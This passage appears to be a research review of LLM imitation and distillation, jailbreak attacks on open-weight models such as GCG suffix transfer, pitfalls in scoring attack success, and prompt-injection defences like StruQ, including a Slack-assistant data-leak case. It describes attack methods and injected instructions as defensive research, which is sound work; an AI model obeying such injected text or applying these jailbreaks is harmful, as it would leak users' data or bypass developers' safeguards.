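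Gudibande and colleagues argue that ChatGPT had learned far more in pretraining than LLaMA had. Their imitation data was about a thousandth the size of pretraining data, too little to make up the difference. They also warn that if the teacher model's answers contain facts the student model hasn't learned, training on them may teach it to guess.

Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and trained students on those alone:

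| Natural Questions score | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 20 |
| After broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| After narrow imitation | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the larger student closed 7 of the 11 points between its base model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one behaviour is far more feasible than copying a whole model. Format probably explains part of the result. The test counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches the reference, which penalises a student trained to reply in full paragraphs and favours one trained on answers of a few words. Six thousand questions can't cover many of the facts in the test, so the narrow students probably got better at stating facts LLaMA had already learned.

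The student models' output also became less toxic as the researchers added data, because the models learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT does. A model trained on a commercial assistant's answers may therefore have some safety tuning even if its builder never added any.

Gudibande and colleagues list several weaknesses in their evidence. ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in training, which would exaggerate its lead. They trained the students only on ChatGPT's replies and did not use it to give feedback on the students' own answers, and more careful data collection might have worked better. Still, the results are strong evidence against the claims of near parity, because the students earned high ratings without matching ChatGPT's test scores in the same experiment.

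### LIMA and the style hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, asked how much instruction data a model needs. They trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, none of which had answers written by a teacher model. Of these, 750 came from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, the researchers wrote 200, and 50 came from an existing dataset.

Crowd workers compared LIMA, the resulting model, with others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's (Anthropic) 46%, Bard's (Google) 58% and text-davinci-003's 65%. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. The Alpaca comparison is the most informative because both models started from the same base and Alpaca had 52 times as many examples.

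Zhou and colleagues explained the result with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training. Further experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA were consistent with this. Training on up to 16 times as many examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange did not improve the answers, as scored by ChatGPT, while filtering the examples for quality added half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 dialogues to the large model's training data cut its failures in conversation from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

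These results support only part of the hypothesis. They show that a few good examples can teach a style of answering that people like. But nearly all of the measurements are ratings of answers, and Gudibande and colleagues' student models also got good ratings without gaining knowledge. To show that tuning can't add abilities, researchers would have to test abilities directly while adding data. LIMA was also less reliable than its ratings suggest. Zhou and colleagues report that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt often led to a weak answer. Their training data included 13 examples of declining harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

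Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on the need to select training examples as carefully as LIMA did. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, they simply took the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca's data and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on them. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained on LIMA's examples in 46.3% of comparisons, and preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers in 28.3%. The two models' answers were similar in length, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the difference.

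Zhao and colleagues also found small gains on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The base model averaged 53.1%. Training it on LIMA's examples raised the average to 55.9%, and training it instead on the long Alpaca answers, as rewritten by GPT-3.5, raised it to 56.4%. Tuning can therefore raise such scores a little, contrary to the broadest reading of the imitation study. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tuned models had the same knowledge as the base model but had learned to apply it better.

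Their paper also reports win rates for Alpaca and Vicuna that are very far from the parity claimed earlier, though against a stronger opponent, GPT-4-Turbo, than either model faced in 2023. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison in which an even match would be 50%, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna had win rates of 2.59% and 4.16%. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had the same win rate, 2.74%, whether it was trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples or all 52,000 of Alpaca's.

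Later work by Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) found that format and style stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more, according to *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026). *EvoLM* (2025) cites the same work as a challenge to the hypothesis, because scores rose with the number of examples much as they do in pretraining. The 2026 paper also reports that, in new experiments on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 base model, examples that taught only the structure of an answer were enough preparation for reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

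Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of "learned in pretraining". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) offers a definition. For a task T, a target score s and a model M, it can be written as

C(T, s | M) = length of the shortest program that uses M and scores at least s on T

Such a program can include a prompt, examples or a change to the weights. If a short program is enough, the model already contains most of what the task requires. The paper estimates these lengths for mathematics, translation and instruction following. Models could score well after pretraining alone, but often needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to do so. After the later stages of training, they needed less than a kilobyte.

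On this account, pretraining makes an ability reachable and later training makes it easy to reach, which is a weaker claim than the original hypothesis. If reaching an ability takes a gigabyte of extra information, the remaining step is hard to call superficial, since the smallest LLaMA's weights take up only 13 gigabytes.

### Students trained on reasoning traces

The strongest evidence against the 2023 conclusion comes from student models trained on reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with traces and answers from Google's Gemini. They removed any question that either of two Qwen models could solve and chose 1,000 of the rest, favouring a range of topics and long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

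Muennighoff and colleagues tested the student, s1-32B, on AIME 2024 (30 competition math problems), MATH500 (a broader set of competition math problems), and GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science questions). They also tried budget forcing, in which the software stops the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait", so that the model continues and may catch a mistake. The scores below are percentages, and those for the last two models come from their developers' reports.

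| Model, all with 32 billion parameters | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None reported | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B, without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1-32B, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

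The first two rows isolate the effect of tuning, and the gain is large on all three tests. Muennighoff and colleagues think that pretraining had already given the model the ability to reason and that the 1,000 examples activated it, much as in LIMA. Their own automatic grading supports this view. It found only 53.6% of the training solutions correct, and the model is unlikely to have improved by memorising answers when almost half of them were wrong. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states more firmly that the result reveals reasoning ability latent in the pretrained weights.

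That claim goes further than the experiment supports. The student started from a Qwen model that Alibaba had already instruction-tuned on unpublished data, so the latent ability may have come partly from that tuning. The evidence that 1,000 examples are enough is also weak. Under the same settings, the model scored 53.3% on AIME when trained on all 59,000 examples and 50.0% when trained on the chosen 1,000, a difference of one problem out of 30. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full set, so the test could have missed a sizeable benefit from more data. Bespoke-32B and the DeepSeek-R1 distilled model scored higher on AIME, which suggests that more data does help, although their teacher was also different.

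These gains are in problem solving, where Gudibande and colleagues had found no benefit from broad imitation. Their conclusion was therefore too general, although by 2025 the base models were much better, as they had said would be necessary, and the training data included the working as well as the answer. The data also concentrated on mathematics and science, so training on it was closer to their narrow imitation than to copying all of ChatGPT's abilities. None of the three tests measures factual recall separately, where their evidence against imitation was clearest.

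A comparison from 2026 isolates the contribution of the traces. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model on traces from three commercial models. A control student learned from questions and final answers only. The figures are the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs:

| Training data | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
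|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview traces | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 traces | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini traces | 54.78 | 14.83 |

On school mathematics, almost all of the gain came from the traces. On the harder problems, most of it came from the questions and answers, and the traces added between 1 and 5 points. The starting scores were near zero, but the whole rise is not necessarily new ability. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of this model solved 75% of the school problems and 42% of the harder ones, though in a different study with a different test procedure. The base model may have had much of the ability but not usually written out its steps.

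*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that distillation raised students' scores in most settings, but on some tasks it lowered the score of at least one student. In some cases, a small student learned more from a weaker teacher than from a stronger one.

### What instruction tuning can cost

Better answers to instructions can come with losses elsewhere. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two families of code models. One kind of task was infilling, in which the model sees the code before and after a gap and writes the missing part. Another was completion, in which it continues a program from a written description. The table gives the percentage solved on one test of each kind:

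| Model | Infilling, base | Infilling, tuned | Completion, base | Completion, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 48.0 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 69.7 | 57.4 | 54.8 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.3 | 23.6 | 47.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.3 | 11.0 | 56.6 | 60.4 |

Tuning improved completion but damaged infilling, most severely in the largest DeepSeek model. To find out why, Chang and colleagues read samples of the failed answers. For the tuned DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters, 58% of the sampled infilling failures contained extra code that did not belong in the gap, compared with 10% for its base version. Many of these answers may still have included the right code, but a programmer would have had to delete the rest.

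The developers of these models did not publish their training data, so the comparison cannot show which part of the tuning caused the loss. Chang and colleagues therefore tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model themselves, on two public datasets of 75,000 and 110,000 examples, and tested it at 12 points during training. Average infilling scores were about 2% below the base model's in both stages. That drop is small, given that scores on the main infilling test ranged from 37 to 51 across checkpoints.

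The score on BigCodeBench, another completion test, fell further, from 39.7 to 27.9 by the end of training. Alibaba's own tuned version of the same model had improved to 46.5 on that test, so instruction tuning does not inevitably cause the loss, which must depend on the data and method. Training on five per cent of the first dataset brought the model to 81.7% on a standard test of writing programs from instructions. The remaining data added almost nothing to that score, so anyone who needs only that ability could stop early.

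### Repeated training on generated data

Another risk is model collapse, the loss of quality that results from repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models. Generated text overrepresents material to which a model already assigns high probability, so each round of training can make rare material rarer.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, studied repeated training on generated data in five small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In each round, the current model wrote new questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini checked the answers, and the researchers added the results to a growing training set. They then retrained the original model on the whole set, which always included the initial human data. Self-Instruct was one of the methods they tried for writing questions.

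After five rounds, all five models trained with Self-Instruct scored slightly higher on average than at the start across four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. But they scored 0.5 to 0.9 points lower than models trained on the human data alone, so the generated questions had reduced the benefit of the human data. Their scores did not collapse sharply, which Luo and colleagues attribute to keeping the human data in every round.

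An average can also hide losses in particular skills. Luo and colleagues broke down one Llama model's results on school mathematics and found that generated data had improved skills that were already strong, such as problems about money, and weakened others that were already poor, such as algebra. A model that writes its own questions tends to write the kind it can already answer.

To fix this, they identified the skills behind a model's errors and generated questions that exercise those skills. They kept only questions on which the model's plausible answers disagreed moderately, to exclude those that were too easy or far too hard. This raised all five models 0.7 to 1.0 points above the human-data result. One model kept improving for nine rounds, with diminishing gains. Because GPT-5 mini checked the answers, some of the gain may come from distilling a stronger model.

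Collapse was easier to see in a Llama model trained repeatedly on generated encyclopedia text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. On human-written test passages, it rose with each of five generations when the model sampled its training text in the usual way. It stayed stable when they altered the sampling to favour less likely words and selected the results by the same measure of disagreement.

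## Attack experiments on models with open weights

Vicuna fell well short of ChatGPT, but anyone could download its weights, so security researchers could compute gradients on it. They used these gradients to search for jailbreaks, inputs that get a safety-tuned model to answer requests it would normally decline. In 2023 a group led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported that jailbreaks found on Vicuna also worked on ChatGPT. Researchers have tested attacks on Vicuna and Llama 2 ever since, and critics have asked whether the results hold for the systems people actually use.

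Most of these papers report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a successful reply, as defined by some stated rule.

### Why researchers attack the same few models

Gradient-based attacks need a great deal of computation. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, report that one leading attack uses 513,000 model evaluations. A university group can run that many on a model with 7 billion parameters, which fits on one GPU, but would struggle to do so on a model a hundred times as large. Small models are also the norm in language research generally. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, extracted the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018. Models with 7 or 8 billion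 parameters made up 44% of the mentions of open-weight models of known size.

Downloaded weights also stay available, while companies withdraw closed models. Of the 20,575 papers in the audit that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% used at least one version that the company had since deprecated, and 34.3% used one it had shut down. Nobody can rerun experiments on the shut-down versions through an official service. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version, so readers often cannot tell which version produced a result.

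Researchers also want to compare new attacks with old ones, but this is difficult. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), test procedures differ so much that a fair comparison requires reproducing each earlier paper's exact set-up. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that most groups adapt earlier attacks to their own code, and that the computing required discourages outsiders from checking published results. Using the same target model removes at least one source of variation, so researchers have a reason to attack Vicuna when earlier papers have done so.

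Two benchmarks offered a common standard for comparing attacks. The first release of *HarmBench* (2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. Some HarmBench requests come with a realistic context or an image, and its developers trained the scoring classifier to approximate human judgment, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). *JailbreakBench* (2024) archives attack prompts so that later groups can try them without repeating the search. Its developers used 100 harmless requests to measure excessive refusal in Vicuna and Llama 2. They regarded the release as a "version 0" that they would update as the field settled, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

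### The 2023 transfer study

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to search for text that makes the model more likely to agree to a request when added to the prompt. The paper also introduced AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions that later studies still use.

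The first experiment was a search for a separate piece of added text, or suffix, for each of 100 instructions. The attack succeeded on 99 instructions with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and 56 with the Llama 2-Chat of the same size. The second was a search for a single suffix that worked on 25 instructions at once, which was then tried on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of the new instructions with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2-Chat.

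An older automatic method, AutoPrompt, also reached 98% on Vicuna in the second test, so Vicuna was too easy a target to show a difference between the two methods. On Llama 2-Chat, AutoPrompt reached only 35%.

The result that drew most attention was transfer, the success of an attack found on one model when someone uses it on another. Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using the Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a third using those two and two sizes of Guanaco, another assistant built on LLaMA. They tried them on commercial models with 388 instructions that they had not used in the search. The success rates they highlight are 87.9% on GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT), 53.6% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Their detailed results are slightly lower for the two OpenAI models:

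| Attack (success in %) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes found on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The high figures come from the last row, which counts an attack as successful if any of the three suffixes works, or if a longer suffix that joins them does. A single suffix found on Vicuna worked about a third of the time at best. For PaLM-2, the researchers also counted a success if any of eight replies to a prompt was harmful, so its figures are hard to compare with the others. Still, requests without a suffix rarely worked on any of these models, so the suffixes clearly had an effect.

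### Whether Vicuna's training on ChatGPT explains the transfer

Zou and colleagues suggested a reason the attack worked so much better on OpenAI's models than on Claude. LMSYS had trained Vicuna on ChatGPT's answers, which made it in some sense a distilled version of ChatGPT. In research on image classifiers, attacks often transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this by distilling Claude, GPT-4 and others in a similar way and checking whether transfer improved.

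The results from Zou and colleagues give mixed support to the explanation that suffixes found on Vicuna work on GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If that were the main cause, suffixes found only on Vicuna should succeed much more often on GPT-3.5 than on PaLM-2, but success was nearly the same on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, though the eight replies per prompt inflate PaLM-2's figure. Claude's low rates fit the explanation better. But success on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6% with the suffix found using Guanaco as well as Vicuna, and Zou and colleagues thought a content filter might have lowered Claude's rates. They also report that suffixes found on LLaMA models tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a set of closed models, but an average cannot show whether Claude itself became easier to attack.

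Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran something close to the proposed test, using open-weight models as the teachers. They formed three teacher-student pairs from different families, such as a Llama teacher with a Qwen student, and trained each student on its teacher's answers to the 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals of harmful requests to keep the training from weakening its safeguards. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked well on the student transferred better to the teacher after the training than before, whether they came from an existing collection or were newly found on the student.

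They think the training made the two models represent text more similarly. To measure this, they recorded each model's activations on 10,000 harmless prompts and linked each prompt to the 100 others whose activations were closest. The similarity of two models is the number of links they share divided by the number that appear in either, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The similarity between a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student rose from 0.28 to 0.42 after the training. Angell and colleagues also compared 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Attack success on one model always predicted success on another well when the two were very similar, and sometimes when they were not.

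This is good evidence that distillation on harmless answers can improve transfer, but it does not establish how much distillation contributed to the 2023 result. The main experiment compared each student before and after training. Training a second student on an unrelated model's answers would show how much of the improvement depends on the choice of teacher.

Other work suggests that transfer depends on the models' safety tuning and internal workings. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's activations associated with declining a request. It finds that requests that align strongly with this direction are harder to jailbreak, and that suffixes that push the activations further away from it are more likely to transfer to other models. These factors can affect transfer even if neither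 model learned from the other.

Transfer between open models has also been inconsistent. Jain and colleagues tried suffixes found on Vicuna and Guanaco on three other models of similar size, and they succeeded 70% of the time on Falcon, 12% on MPT and 4% on ChatGLM. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found inconsistent transfer among 13 open models. Models trained on preferences were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with suffixes found on those same models, while models that had only been fine-tuned were easy to jailbreak. This is hard to reconcile with the 84% success rate that Zou and colleagues report for Llama 2-Chat, which Meta did train on preferences. Different scoring rules may explain part of the gap.

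### How researchers decide that an attack worked

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, and said that deciding this might take human judgment. Reading thousands of replies is slow, so many researchers use an automatic rule. The simplest rule counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no phrase from a list of common refusals, such as "I'm sorry".

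Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared this rule with two others. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, using 50 AdvBench requests. The second rule used a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. For the third, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters applied the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a scoring method that checks whether an answer would be any use:

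score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 if the reply is a refusal and 0 otherwise, while s and c rate how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. A reply counts as a success if it scores above 0.5. A reply rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and passes, while one rated 3 and 3 scores 0.5 and fails.

| Attack (average success over three models, %) | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Qwen judge |
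|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| None | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks under the first two rules and the worst under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna replies that the classifier had judged and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contained no refusal phrase and nothing harmful.

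The Qwen judge may be wrong elsewhere, since Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to check it against. It disagreed with the classifier in both directions. For example, the classifier found no successes for the fictional scenario, while the Qwen judge found a success rate of more than a third. But the refusal-phrase rule clearly counts too many successes when an attack confuses the model. Angell and colleagues ran into the same problem and warn that weak judges greatly overstate transfer.

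*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluated attacks by success rate alone. Such studies have no second measure that would reveal an error in the scoring rule.

The number of tries matters as well. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

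1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, it has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, although the attack is no better. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 harmful requests 100 times without any attack. Every request succeeded at least once under the refusal-phrase rule, and half did according to the Qwen judge. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request, but the result still suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence of a reliable safeguard.

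The number and arrangement of tries can also change which attack looks best. In one comparison on Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat the fictional scenario by 32 percentage points. After the researchers rearranged the tries and limited each attack to five, the rewriting attack lost by 50 percentage points.

### Vicuna's weak safeguards

Success on Vicuna means less than success on a model that reliably refuses. Vicuna probably learned to refuse mostly from the refusals in its ChatGPT conversations. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured how often it answers harmful requests with no attack at all, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench:

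| Tries per request | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 4% |
| 15 | 83% | 7% |
| 36 | 94% | 9% |
| 80 | 98% | 9% |

With 15 tries, GCG suffixes succeeded on 100% of the requests to Vicuna and 42% of those to Llama 2. However, they raised the success rate more on Llama 2, by 35 percentage points compared with 17 on Vicuna.

Nguyen and colleagues found a still smaller gain on Vicuna. Their Qwen judge counted 17 successes in 50 for GCG and 12 for plain requests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They ran a shorter search than Zou and colleagues did, so their figure may understate what GCG can do.

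Luo and Han compared defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 because attacks often succeed on both, which leaves more room for a defence to show an effect, and because both are cheap to test. These are sensible reasons for using Vicuna to rank defences, but they do not make it a good model for judging how dangerous an attack is.

A study can answer much of the objection by including a better-protected model, as Zou and colleagues did, or by reporting the rate without an attack. The industry consortium MLCommons includes the second approach in its own standard. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares each system's results with and without an attack and calls the difference the Resilience Gap. MLCommons acknowledges that choices in the evaluation process can still affect the outcome.

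### What researchers attack now

Newer models have largely replaced Vicuna and Llama 2 in general research. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) trained classifiers to identify the language models used, not just mentioned, in papers from all fields, producing a final dataset of 157,446 papers. Among those from the first half of 2026 that used more than one model family, 62.1% used Qwen and 41.3% used Llama, which had peaked at 58.7% in 2024. This is stronger evidence than Keenable's count of titles and abstracts, in which Llama was ahead. Dong and colleagues also found more papers using models from Meta, Llama's developer (15,126), than Alibaba's Qwen models (8,788), but their total includes papers from earlier years, before Qwen became popular.

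Neither count separates out attack papers, where the change seems slower. Xu and colleagues tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with much larger open models and several closed ones. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) used Qwen2.5 and two versions of Llama 3, citing their popularity, low training cost and reproducibility. But *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) used Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and both Vicuna and Llama 2 appear in the 2026 experiments of Nguyen and colleagues and of Luo and Han. These few papers suggest that small Llama 3 and Qwen models are now the usual choice, and that researchers often keep Vicuna or Llama 2 for comparison with earlier work.

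### Results on newer and larger systems

Jain and colleagues doubt that attacks on open-weight models matter much in themselves, because anyone with the weights can remove the safety tuning by training the model further and then doesn't need a jailbreak. If they are right, the practical importance of these experiments depends largely on whether the results carry over to closed systems.

Tests on small models can overstate or understate how vulnerable larger models are. *JailMeter* (2026) reports new scores for 11 attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models. But some small models resisted only because they could not follow a complicated attack prompt and gave irrelevant answers, whereas larger models could follow it. A low success rate on a small model may therefore reflect its limited ability rather than its safeguards.

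Luo and Han's results allow a direct comparison of old and newer targets. The table gives success as a percentage of the same 100 requests:

| Attack | Tries | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 83 | 7 | 22 | 56 | 7 | 5 |
| GCG | 15 | 100 | 42 | 40 | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| Adaptive | 15 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 44 |
| None | 36 | 94 | 9 | 26 | 63 | 8 | 6 |
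| SeqBreak | 36 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 60 |

GCG still worked on GPT-3.5, the model for which Zou and colleagues reported the best transfer. GCG did only a little better than plain requests on GPT-4o, and no better than plain requests on Claude Sonnet 4.

Other attacks transferred much better. Luo and Han classify Adaptive, like GCG, as an attack prepared on an open model. It succeeded on 44% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 but only 2% of those to Llama 2, so testing it on Llama 2 alone would have made it look ineffective. SeqBreak, which uses a fixed template and needs no access to weights, succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. GCG's poor transfer therefore does not mean that these models were hard to jailbreak.

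A separate experiment with newer models also found little transfer for GCG in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in data that the model processes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports how suffixes that had succeeded on Qwen3-4B performed on seven other models. They worked roughly 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, including one with 235 billion parameters, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, with suffixes designed for many tasks working 7.7% of the time. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that similar models tend to share weaknesses. It also suggests that a small open model can stand in, at least roughly, for a much larger one from the same family.

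Researchers have less evidence about the strongest commercial systems. Luo and Han left them out of their main tests because attacks almost never succeeded in trial runs, which left nothing to compare. The tests would also have been expensive, and a provider may apply stricter filters to an account that repeatedly breaks its rules, so results could change from one run to the next.

Those near-zero rates are for published attacks, which developers have had time to study. Zou and colleagues showed their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing and expected their own examples to stop working. GCG may have a low rate today partly because developers have defended against it, and a new attack could do better.

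Comparisons between defences may carry over to other models better than attack success rates do. Luo and Han used Vicuna and GPT-3.5 to choose combinations of defences, the strongest of which cut attack success by an average of 97.4%. It did about as well on two newer small models, cutting attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4 mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This combination screens or rewrites the model's input and checks its output, so it depends little on how the developer trained the model. Defences that rely on a model's internals can transfer less well. *SoK* (2025), a separate paper from Xu and colleagues' survey, found that one such defence, GradientCuff, worked well against one multi-turn attack on Llama 3 but lost that advantage on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, probably because Vicuna's safety tuning was too weak to support it.

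## Defence experiments that start from a base model

The strongest defence that Luo and Han found works outside the model. A defender who starts from a base model can also change what the model learns during instruction tuning. Researchers have tried this against prompt injection and plain harmful requests.

### Prompt injection and the choice of starting point

Many programs use a language model to process outside text, such as an email or a web page. The program combines this text with the developer's instruction, and the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in the outside text, and the model may obey it. This attack is called prompt injection. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that asks a model to score job applicants from 1 to 10. An applicant could add a line to the résumé, in type too small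 for a person to notice, telling the model to print 10.

The follow-up paper, *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), describes an attack on a real product. The security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could post an instruction in a public Slack channel, where Slack's AI assistant would retrieve it while answering someone else. The assistant then produced a link that, once clicked, sent the attacker information from a private channel.

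In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and asks for something harmful, whereas in a prompt injection the user and the developer are both honest. Safety tuning does not help much against prompt injection, because the injected request can be as innocent as "print 10" and contain nothing the model has learned to decline.

Chen and colleagues see ordinary instruction tuning as a main cause of vulnerability to prompt injection. A base model does not follow instructions, including injected ones. Ordinary tuning teaches it to act on instructions wherever they appear in the input. A defender who starts with the base model can teach it from the outset to follow instructions in only one part of the input. Starting from the base model also allows a controlled comparison with a copy tuned in the ordinary way.

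### How StruQ works

StruQ, short for structured queries, uses reserved markers, a filter and altered training data to separate instructions from data in a language model's input. The same idea was the lasting fix for a similar problem in databases decades ago, when attackers typed commands into web forms and databases ran them.

Alpaca's training format labels each part of a query with ordinary text, such as "### Instruction:", which anyone can type into an email. StruQ replaces these labels with new tokens that have no other use. Each new token starts with the internal representation of the text it replaces, because instruction tuning was not enough for the model to learn one from scratch.

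The filter deletes any text in the incoming data that would turn into a reserved token. It runs repeatedly until nothing changes, since deleting one marker can join the two halves of another. It also deletes double hash marks, because imitations of the old labels still fooled the model to some extent.

StruQ trains the model to ignore any instructions that remain in the data. Suppose a program sorts email with the instruction "Is this email trying to sell me something? Answer yes or no." An email offers a chat about a company's solutions, so the correct answer is yes. If the email ends with "Output no.", an ordinary assistant may well reply no. StruQ's training set includes many cases like this one, each paired with the correct answer to the original question.

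In symbols, an ordinary training example has an instruction p, some data d and an answer r. StruQ takes another example at random, with instruction p′ and data d′, and appends both to the data. The loss becomes

L = −log P(r | p, d + p′ + d′)

where P is the probability the model assigns to the answer. The answer r is unchanged, so following p′ earns the model nothing. The stray instructions come from the same dataset as the real ones, and the model therefore can't tell them apart by topic or wording and has to rely on position.

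Half of the training examples stay unchanged, to keep the model useful. A quarter get only a stray instruction, and a quarter get a fake answer followed by a stray instruction, as though the first task were already finished. Examples with no data also stay unchanged.

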